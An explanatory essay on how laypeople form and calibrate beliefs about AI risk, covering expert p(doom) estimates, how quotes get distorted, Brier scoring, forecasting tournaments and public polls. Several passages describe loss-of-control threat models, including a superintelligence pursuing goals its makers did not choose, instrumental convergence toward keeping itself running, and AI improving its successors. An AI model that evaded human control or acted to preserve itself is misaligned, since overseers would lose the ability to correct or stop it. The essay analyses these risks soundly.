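# How Non-Specialists Form and Calibrate Beliefs About AI Risk from Expert Sources

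## What a non-specialist has to judge

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk is a loose term for the harms that AI systems might cause, from fraud and lost jobs to human extinction. Researchers disagree about how large these risks are, partly over technical evidence that few people can read. Non-specialists, or laypeople, cannot assess that evidence directly and have to rely on others. Most of them learn what experts think secondhand, from news stories, posts, friends or chatbots.

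Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026, he used the social network X to back his colleague Jacob Coxon, who had resigned with a public warning. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quotes what Hubinger wrote about the chance of that happening: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." To assess that number, an ordinary reader would need to know how Hubinger thinks it would happen, whether he assumes that governments do nothing, what evidence moved him, and whether people in his line of work have been right about such things before, very little of which fits in a post.

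High intelligence does not make up for a lack of expertise in AI risk. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute in 2026 while disclaiming any expertise. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes the debate as having layers, starting with the objections that occur to people first, followed by the usual replies and then the replies to those. He admits that until recently his own objections came from the first layer, including the objection that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anybody. After much more reading, he was still too uncertain to recommend a position.

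### One phrase, several risks

Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance to design a pathogen or write malware. Job loss can happen even when nobody intends harm and the systems work as intended, because employers need fewer staff. Accidents come from careless organisations, such as a developer that has a weak safety culture or lets a dangerous model leak. Loss of control, which is Hubinger's worry, means that a system far more capable than its makers pursues goals they did not choose, and they cannot stop it.

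Extinction belongs on a different list because it is an outcome and the others are causes. An engineered pathogen could in principle kill everyone even if humans kept full control of AI. Humans could also lose control of AI and survive. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, distinguished the two in a post that Axios quoted in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. He expects that, without better alignment, people will "permanently lose control" of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability), but he says only that "most people could die" as a result.

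Specialists divide AI risk even more finely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks anonymously, read one another's reasons and could revise their ratings. The panel gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. That looks worse than Hubinger's figure, and the period is half as long. But the study defined a catastrophe as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy, so a financial disaster that killed nobody would count. Readers also can't add the 18 chances together to get an overall risk, because the total would exceed 100%, several catastrophes could happen together, and an AI that helped somebody make a bioweapon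 would fit under two headings.

Knowledge of one risk is a poor guide to knowledge of another, even among professionals. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academic researchers. All of them knew something about machine-learning algorithms, but 63% had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", a basic idea in arguments about loss of control. It means that advanced systems with very different goals will tend to share certain sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. The safety researchers knew this idea but were weaker on the harder parts of ordinary machine learning. The percentages are rough, because only about ten safety researchers took part and about one in ten of the people invited replied.

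*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys, found that among the public, too, people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic in general and more worried about particular uses. Similarly, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman considers fears of extinction "widely exaggerated", but in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) he still wants immediate attention given to people who use AI to concentrate power or manipulate others. Asking whether he is "worried about AI" would therefore not get a useful answer.

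### What p(doom) measures

AI researchers call the kind of number Hubinger gave p(doom), short for "probability of doom". It is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The economist and columnist Harford (2026) called the term "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*. Nobody has settled which catastrophes count as comparable, by what date they would have to happen, or what assumptions the estimate should make.

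Lists of these numbers tend to hide differences in what people were estimating. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) listed five well-known people's estimates in one column, from above 0% for Sam Altman of OpenAI to above 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, without noting which outcome each had estimated. The list gives 10–25% for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but the 25% he gave Axios was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies.

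Surveys have the advantage of fixed wording, but the wording differs between surveys. In 2023, Grace et al. surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. In one version of the question, they asked for the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience of a talk at Harvard the same question, but told them to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". The table lists these estimates alongside some from individuals.

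| Who | Outcome | Time span | Condition | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | All humans killed | Ten years | None stated | Over 10% | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | Human extinction | None stated | None stated | 10–20% | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | None stated | 25% | Axios |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Human extinction | None stated | None stated | About 50% | Klainerman |
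| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% | Klainerman |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Kestin and Soares |
| 89 people before a Harvard talk, 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | Companies largely unimpeded | Median in the 40–60% band | Kestin and Soares |
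| 272 experts, on "dangerous capabilities" | A million deaths, $100 billion lost, or similar | Five years | Business as usual | 21.5% | Saeri and colleagues |

Two people who both put the risk at 10% may disagree widely if one means the next ten years and the other means the century, because risk accumulates over time. If the chance is *p* in each decade, the chance over *n* decades is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A steady 10% per decade from now until 2100 would come to about 54%. A total of 5% by 2100, spread the same way, is only about 0.7% per decade.

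Extinction is one way for "extinction or disempowerment" to happen, so nobody can consistently give extinction alone a higher probability.

The conditions attached to an estimate are the easiest part to overlook. Williams's 70% applies only to a world without regulation or a slowdown. A reader who accepts that figure, but thinks there is a 50% chance of such measures and would put the risk at 10% with them, gets an overall risk of 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10%, or 40%. In the Delphi study, the panel gave 18 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, but only five when it assumed practical safety measures. Kestin and Soares accept that the condition they added may have raised the Harvard answers. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the wording.

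Some critics think the numbers are empty however carefully people label them. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", because AI has never caused an extinction from which to calculate a rate. She is right that nobody has measured anything. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the researcher survey, concedes that the answers are rough guesses. She defends them because they disproved a common belief that nobody working in AI was worried, and because policy has to rest on somebody's guess anyway. That seems a fair defence of asking the question. It is a much weaker defence of relying on the exact figure, which Grace does not recommend. Axios adds that a passenger who heard "10%" about an aircraft would get off, whereas inside an AI company the same figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

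### Who counts as an expert

Machine-learning researchers build and study AI systems, so they can judge what current methods do well and where they fail, but many have spent little time thinking about extinction. Grace reports that survey respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence, as she argues, that a worried minority did not produce the result, but it also means that some of the answers were first guesses.

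Safety researchers know the arguments and experiments on deception and control better than anyone, but people who already fear a catastrophe are presumably more likely to enter the field. In Field's survey, safety researchers strongly disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated (average agreement 1.57 out of 5), while industry staff leaned towards agreeing (3.57).

Company leaders see unreleased models, budgets and plans that outsiders do not. They also have money at stake, and observers can interpret that interest in opposite ways. Some thought Hubinger's post was a blunder, while others thought it was marketing ahead of a share offering. Economists know how earlier technologies changed employment and how quickly firms adopt new tools. This knowledge is directly relevant to job loss but hardly relevant to whether engineers can control a superintelligence.

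Forecasters specialise in turning scattered evidence into probabilities. The best of them, superforecasters, have been unusually accurate in scored tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. Their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ from those of subject specialists by roughly a factor of ten, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Campaigners know one side's case thoroughly and choose their evidence to support it. Nate Soares, the speaker at Harvard, heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that opposes building superintelligence under present conditions. He also co-wrote the paper that measured his audience's reaction, which is a reason to read its interpretation with some care.

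One person can hold several of these roles, as Hubinger does, and public statements make them harder to tell apart. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* with hundreds of signatures. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and names pandemics and nuclear war as other societal-scale risks. The organisers sorted signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Amodei is in the first group with Hinton, while Altman is in the second with a congressman, a professor of climate science and Bill Gates.

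Signing that sentence commits a person to a view about priorities. The sentence gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign honestly. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and described a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which turned a shared call for attention into a comparison of size before any journalist had reported on it.

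### From the expert to the reader

Hubinger's remark changed in similar ways as it spread. It first lost information when he posted the number without the reasoning behind it. He did clarify that he thinks the risk from present models is low, and that he fears a superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve their own successors. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* included that clarification in the article, but someone who read only the headline could easily suppose that Hubinger meant the chatbot on their phone.

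Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, then conflated two people by attaching Hubinger's ten years to Coxon's resignation. Coxon had written "by the end of the decade", had given no percentage, and had worked on pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, not on safety. Careful readers also make mistakes. Shendruk quotes "within the next decade" correctly but restates it a few lines later as "by 2030". At a steady rate, a 10% risk over ten years leaves between 4% and 5% for the period to the end of 2030, so the new date more than doubles the risk claimed for that period, in an article written to warn people off such claims.

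Reports of expert views can also change the outcome being described. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) refers to extinction in its headline, but reports that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which is a different event. Grace and her colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Field, also writing academically, summarized this as roughly 40% giving more than a 10% chance to "catastrophic outcomes".

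By the time the remark comes up in conversation, it may have been shortened to "Anthropic says there's a one in ten chance AI kills us all". This version presents a personal opinion as a company's position and leaves out the references to ten years and superintelligence. A listener who checks with a chatbot may be falsely reassured that the figure is settled. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of the human researchers.

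The listener now has a number without most of what gave it meaning, and may feel quite sure of it anyway. The first question is where that confidence comes from, if not from understanding. The second is what people conclude when they find that experts disagree, and how a novice can choose between them, a problem the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out. The third is what makes a layperson's judgement more accurate. This is harder to establish than whether the judgement changed, because it requires scoring forecasts against events.

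## What calibration means and how forecasts about AI have scored

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, and her other forecasts, such as 20% and 90%, match how often it rains too. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so one dry day after a 70% forecast doesn't show that she is poorly calibrated. A single outcome can show that only if she said 0% and it rained, or said 100% and it stayed dry.

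A forecaster can be well calibrated and useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, she could say 30% every morning and be well calibrated in the long run, but her forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. They lack resolution, because they don't separate wet days from dry ones. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) calls resolution "discrimination" and describes it as consistently giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

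Confidence is how sure someone is of an estimate. Two people can both put p(doom) at 10% with different levels of confidence. One has followed the arguments for years and would barely change her estimate after another news story, while the other picked a number that sounded moderate and might say 30% tomorrow. Forecasters often express confidence as a range. If a forecaster gives ranges that she thinks each have an 80% chance of containing the answer, about one answer in five should fall outside them. If half fall outside, she is overconfident, even if her central guesses are decent.

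Agreeing with experts is different from being well calibrated, because a layperson who copies an expert's probabilities will be only as well calibrated as the expert. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, specialists in a 2022 tournament gave only an 8.6% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025, and a reader who had adopted their forecast would have been just as surprised.

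### The Brier score

Researchers usually score a set of forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

*N* is the number of questions, *f*ᵢ is the forecaster's probability for question *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Merkle and Hartman add the error on "yes" to the error on "no", which doubles every score.

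Forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by exaggerating. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If she says 100%, it is 0.3 × 1², or 0.30. Any forecast other than 70% gives her a higher, and so worse, expected score.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score has three parts:

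Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, group together the forecasts that have the same probability. If group *k* contains *n*ₖ forecasts of *f*ₖ, a share *ō*ₖ of the events in that group happened, and *ō* is the share that happened overall, then:

- reliability = (1/*N*) × Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *ō*ₖ)²
- resolution = (1/*N*) × Σ *n*ₖ(*ō*ₖ − *ō*)²
- uncertainty = *ō*(1 − *ō*)

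Reliability, despite its name, measures miscalibration, so a low figure is good. The formula subtracts resolution because a high figure is good. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and is greatest when half of the events happen.

Two forecasters answer ten yes-or-no questions about AI, five of which turn out "yes". The cautious forecaster gives each question a 50% chance of "yes", while the bold one gives five of them a 90% chance and the other five 10%.

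| | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 50% on all ten | 90% on five, 10% on five |
| Events that happened | 5 of 10 | 4 of the 5 at 90%, 1 of the 5 at 10% |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.01 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The bold forecaster is slightly overconfident, since only 80% of her 90% events happened, but she still wins comfortably because she could tell likely events from unlikely ones. If she had said 80% and 20% instead, she would have scored 0.16. Her boldness would have hurt her score if she had known less. She was on the right side of eight questions. With seven she would have scored 0.25, the same as someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time, and with six she would have scored 0.33.

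The parts of a Brier score are less trustworthy than the total when the questions cover different subjects, as questions about AI do. Merkle and Hartman point out that the parts depend on which answer counts as the event. Suppose someone reverses the bold forecaster's five 10% questions, so that "Will a model pass this test?" becomes "Will every model fail this test?" She now says 90% ten times, and eight of the ten events happen. Her Brier score is still 0.17, but her resolution drops to zero. The cautious forecaster goes from perfect calibration to a reliability figure of 0.09, though her beliefs are the same.

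### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if extinction does not happen, because otherwise no one would be left to score them. The usual scoring methods would therefore favour whoever gave the lowest probability, and a forecast of 0% would score perfectly however great the danger had been.

A decade without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the risk is 10% per decade, which is roughly Hubinger's figure, or 1% per decade. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the 10% view was right falls from 50% to 0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99), or about 48%.

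Many estimates also run to 2100, so they can't be fully scored for a long time. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because the questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve and those that resolve soon may not matter much.

Forecasts of rare disasters that leave survivors are easier to score in principle, but the Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If a disaster happens, someone who gave it 1% scores 0.980 and someone who gave it 0.1% scores 0.998, despite the tenfold difference between their forecasts. Karger and colleagues prefer a logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. That gives −4.6 for the 1% forecast, −6.9 for the 0.1% forecast, and minus infinity for a forecast of 0%. They also recommend checking forecasts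 against one another. For example, someone who thinks war is less likely in the next three years than in one of those years has made an error that can be found immediately. Such checks catch contradictions, but consistent forecasts can still be far too high or too low.

### What researchers can score instead

The obvious substitute is to score people on AI questions that resolve within a few years, such as how well models will do on a particular test. This is the only substitute that compares a forecast of AI's future with what then happens. It has two problems, and luck is the easier one to underestimate. In the mathematical model in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), even 100 questions are not enough to reveal differences in long-run accuracy. Suppose that every event on a list has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time and scores 0.25, while someone who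 is ten points off on every question expects to score 0.26. With a gap that small, the worse forecaster would win by luck about one time in seven over 100 questions, and nearly one time in three over 38. A short list of results is therefore a poor way to rank people who are all fairly good, though real tournaments are not decided purely by luck, and superforecasters have stayed accurate for two years running across hundreds of questions.

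The other problem is that forecasting skill may not carry over from one question to another. Someone could be excellent at predicting next year's benchmark scores, which is largely a matter of reading a trend, and still be hopeless at judging whether people could keep control of a superintelligence.

Researchers can also test whether people know what experts believe by comparing their guesses with existing surveys of experts. Karger and colleagues propose a more demanding version for skilled forecasters, which they call reciprocal scoring. Organisers randomly assign forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts another team's median forecast. The teams can learn their scores within days, even if the question is about a pandemic 25 years away. Karger and colleagues call this a "silver standard" and advise treating it warily, because it measures how well teams know one another's opinions.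 Teams that all share the same mistake will still score well.

A third possibility is to look at how people respond to evidence. A careful experiment should change someone's belief more than an anecdote does, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Someone who puts a risk at 10% and sees evidence that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't should move to about 18%. If the evidence is ten times as likely, she should move to about 53%. But somebody has to judge how strong the evidence is, and specialists on AI risk often disagree about that. People can also update correctly from a bad starting point. Someone who started at 1% and saw the stronger evidence would move to only about 9%.

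Forecasters can revise their estimates in the right direction for reasons other than new evidence. AI researchers' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, moved from 2061 in results published in 2018 to 2047 in a 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the researchers were learning from progress or following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away.

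In the last substitute, researchers ask people factual questions about AI and how sure they are of each answer, then check whether they are surer when they are right. This test is quick and needs no forecasts, but leaving out forecasts also limits it, because a person may have a good sense of which facts about chatbots she knows and no such sense about superintelligence. A person can also pass while being badly overconfident, for instance by being 99% sure of her right answers and 95% sure of her wrong ones.

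### The 2022 tournament

Much of what is known about the accuracy of forecasts about AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, who included superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, answered 172 questions. By mid-2025, 38 of these had resolved, and the institute scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

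Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities that they assigned to four results that then occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
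| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise than as four. Treating them as independent would exaggerate how badly the forecasters did. The superforecasters' figures would then imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The experts did better on AI but had no lead overall, perhaps because they also expected more technical change than superforecasters on the climate questions, and that change didn't happen. The experts' median forecast was that machines would be taking 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air a year by 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

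The institute also questioned educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, equivalent to about the 3rd percentile. This is the best direct evidence that laypeople's forecasts on such subjects are less accurate than those of people who forecast or study them for a living. It doesn't show whether the laypeople lacked knowledge or lacked effort or practice.

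The professionals did not do especially well, though. Individual forecasters beat neither a forecast of no change nor one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend. Collective forecasts have done reasonably well elsewhere. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions in which they broadly matched how often things happened, with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

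The tournament was partly meant to test whether people who are good at short-range forecasting take a particular view of long-range risk. If they did, a non-specialist would have a reason to lean towards that view. The institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

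Forecasting skill may still be relevant to AI risk despite this result. With 38 questions, luck accounts for a good part of anyone's score, and random error in a score pushes any correlation towards zero. The participants were also a select group with similar accuracy. The most and least accurate types of participant differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which left few really bad forecasters for comparison. Still, nobody can cite this tournament as evidence that the people with the best record were the worried ones, or that they were the calm ones.

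### Forecasts since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly survey, known as LEAP, that should eventually give a better answer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes how the survey tracks the forecasts of AI experts, superforecasters and the general public on the same questions. *Wave 2* (2025) reports second-round answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The public sample consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier research, and the organisers reweight it to match the US population. Reweighting can correct for differences in age or education but not for this greater engagement, so the participants' forecasts may well be better than the average American's.

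In the first three rounds, the public expected less progress than experts on 71% of the forecasts and more on 21%. This alone doesn't make the public wrong, but the early results have gone against people who expected less progress. The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. One question in a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, asked what the record would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

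LEAP also asked the same panellists twice, in mid-2025 and nine months later, to rate how important AI will be by 2040. They used a ten-point scale on which credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. The experts' average rating rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The public's average started lowest and moved least, by 0.07. The public may have ignored nine months of evidence, but the data don't show how much its rating should have changed.

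Some LEAP questions ask panellists to predict the panel's own future opinions, and readers can easily mistake the answers for forecasts about the world. Panellists predicted, on average, that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that events had matched a scenario of rapid AI progress. The organisers first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after critics objected. A panellist who was certain that rapid progress would not happen could still have answered 23%, if they expected 23% of the panel to say wrongly that it had.

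In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a writer and LEAP panel member, compared 18 months of forecasts by several groups with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who had taken their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Todd expected faster progress than most, but many of his own forecasts were still too slow. He attributes this mainly to hedging between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and to underrating how quickly test scores climb once they leave the bottom of the scale.

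A survey of a more specialised group had mixed results. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI fairly soon, made forecasts for the end of that year. The research group Epoch AI found that their median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close. The table lists some of these forecasts alongside ones that Todd discusses.

| Question | Forecasters | Forecast | Result | Source |
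|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers, 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 | Todd |
| Score on FrontierMath | 421 survey respondents | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
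| Score on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test | 421 survey respondents | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| Score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test | 421 survey respondents | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% | Epoch AI |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 421 survey respondents | $16 billion by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 421 survey respondents | 2% by end of 2025 | About 0.6% | Epoch AI |

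Most of these figures compare a single best guess with the result. They show which way people erred, but measuring calibration would require probabilities or ranges for many questions. Todd reports ranges for five of his formal forecasts. Three of the results fell within his ranges, and the other two forecasts were much too slow. This hints at overconfidence, but five forecasts are far too few to measure it.

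Scoring forecasts before their deadline also introduces a bias. If someone predicts that a model will reach a certain score by 2030, fast progress can show in 2026 that her forecast was too slow, but she can't be shown to have been too optimistic until 2030. A tally made halfway through will therefore overrepresent forecasts that were too slow. This can't explain the whole pattern, because the 2022 tournament's AI questions had also resolved against those who expected slower progress, and some of the misses are enormous.

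Not all forecasts underestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, described AI reaching superintelligence within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, project members Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. Earlier checks had mixed results. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written soon after ChatGPT appeared, reviewed what 352 AI researchers had predicted about 32 milestones six years before and judged their forecasts on the whole "just right". An Open Philanthropy analysis of the forecasting site Metaculus found that its users had underestimated progress on benchmarks. A reader who added a few years' progress to every expert forecast would have done well lately, but progress has been fast in this period and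 the same adjustment may not work in the next.

### What slow forecasts imply about risk

People often move straight from "experts underestimated AI" to "experts underestimate the danger", which skips a step. If a catastrophe requires AI of a certain power, its probability by some date is the chance that such AI exists by then, multiplied by the chance that it leads to catastrophe if it does. Suppose someone gave such AI a 20% chance of existing by 2035 and a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe if it did, for an overall risk of 2%. If faster progress convinces her to raise the 20% to 60%, and she leaves the 10% unchanged, her overall risk triples to 6%.

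The same news matters much less to an estimate for the whole century, because fast progress mostly brings the danger forward. In LEAP's 2026 survey, the median expert already gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If we use that as a rough stand-in for the chance of powerful AI, going from 80% to certainty would raise an estimate of the risk before 2100 by only a quarter.

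The forecasting record provides little evidence about the chance of catastrophe once powerful AI exists. Faster progress could raise that chance by giving developers and governments less time to prepare. The chance could fall if the same systems turned out to be useful for defence or safety research, or easier to control than people had feared. The errors forecasters made about mathematics tests in 2022 do not show that they were wrong about any of this.

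Some results are more closely related to risk than a mathematics test is. The respondents in Epoch AI's analysis gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers from "medium" to "high" during 2025, which it did. They gave 60% and 65% chances to smaller increases, from "low" to "medium", in cybersecurity and in models' ability to act on their own, and those happened too. A single event with a 30% chance happening is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but Epoch AI concludes from the forecasters' reasons that many made a specific error, which was not expecting models to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI's rating describes what a model could help someone do, not how many attacks have happened.

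AI's economic effects don't necessarily keep pace with its abilities. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by late 2026, even though they had badly underestimated the models' abilities. In Epoch AI's data, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same on the year's questions as people who expected them later.

Most groups' recent AI forecasts have not been hype, which weakens one argument for staying calm, that fears of AI must be hype because AI forecasts always are. To use evidence about capabilities to argue that the risk is higher or lower, people need to say in advance which results would change their minds and by how much. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this by asking 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger to look together for questions that will resolve by 2030 and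 whose answers would change their estimates the most.

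## What polls show people believe, and how firmly

Pollsters usually ask people how they feel and rarely ask for forecasts that a tournament can score. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on September 30, 73% of Americans were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

That figure doesn't show how likely they think the threat is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably be very concerned because the loss would be so great, while someone who puts it at 20% may be less concerned because they have got used to the idea. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, raised the same problem with an earlier YouGov question. Someone who says they are "concerned" may mean that the outcome is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it.

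A policy preference doesn't reveal a probability either. Quinnipiac University found that 86% of Americans would make AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. People who think extinction is likely would presumably agree, but so would people who worry about fraud and never think about extinction. A firmly held belief lasts from one month to the next, survives a rewording of the question and has some effect on what the person does. One poll can record concern, probabilities and preferences, but finding out whether a belief is firm takes repeated or varied questions.

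### The general mood

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Max Roser, 2026) compares five recent American surveys that used probability samples. For these samples, pollsters pick people at random, from phone numbers or home addresses, so that nearly everyone has a chance of selection. All five surveys, including one from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, found more negative than positive views of AI. The table gives results from the other four.

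| Pollster | Fieldwork in 2026 | Adults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | March 19–23 | 1,397 | 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 34% more good |
| Gallup and Bentley University | May 4–11 | 3,270 | 9% chose the positive answer |
| Pew | June 22–28 | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited, 37% equally both, 9% more excited |
| Ipsos | October 9–13 | 2,545 | 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" |

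Unlike Quinnipiac, Pew offered a middle answer. The negative share is about the same in both polls, but the positive share is 9% in Pew's and 34% in Quinnipiac's. This suggests that many people who choose the middle answer would choose the positive one if there were no middle option. But the questions differ in other ways too, and a person can expect AI to do more good than harm without being excited about it.

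Wording can even change whether more people expect good or harm from AI. In early 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected more good than harm, while 41% expected more harm. About two months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected more good and 31% more harm. Rethink Priorities let people choose from more degrees of good and harm, and Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people picture something hostile.

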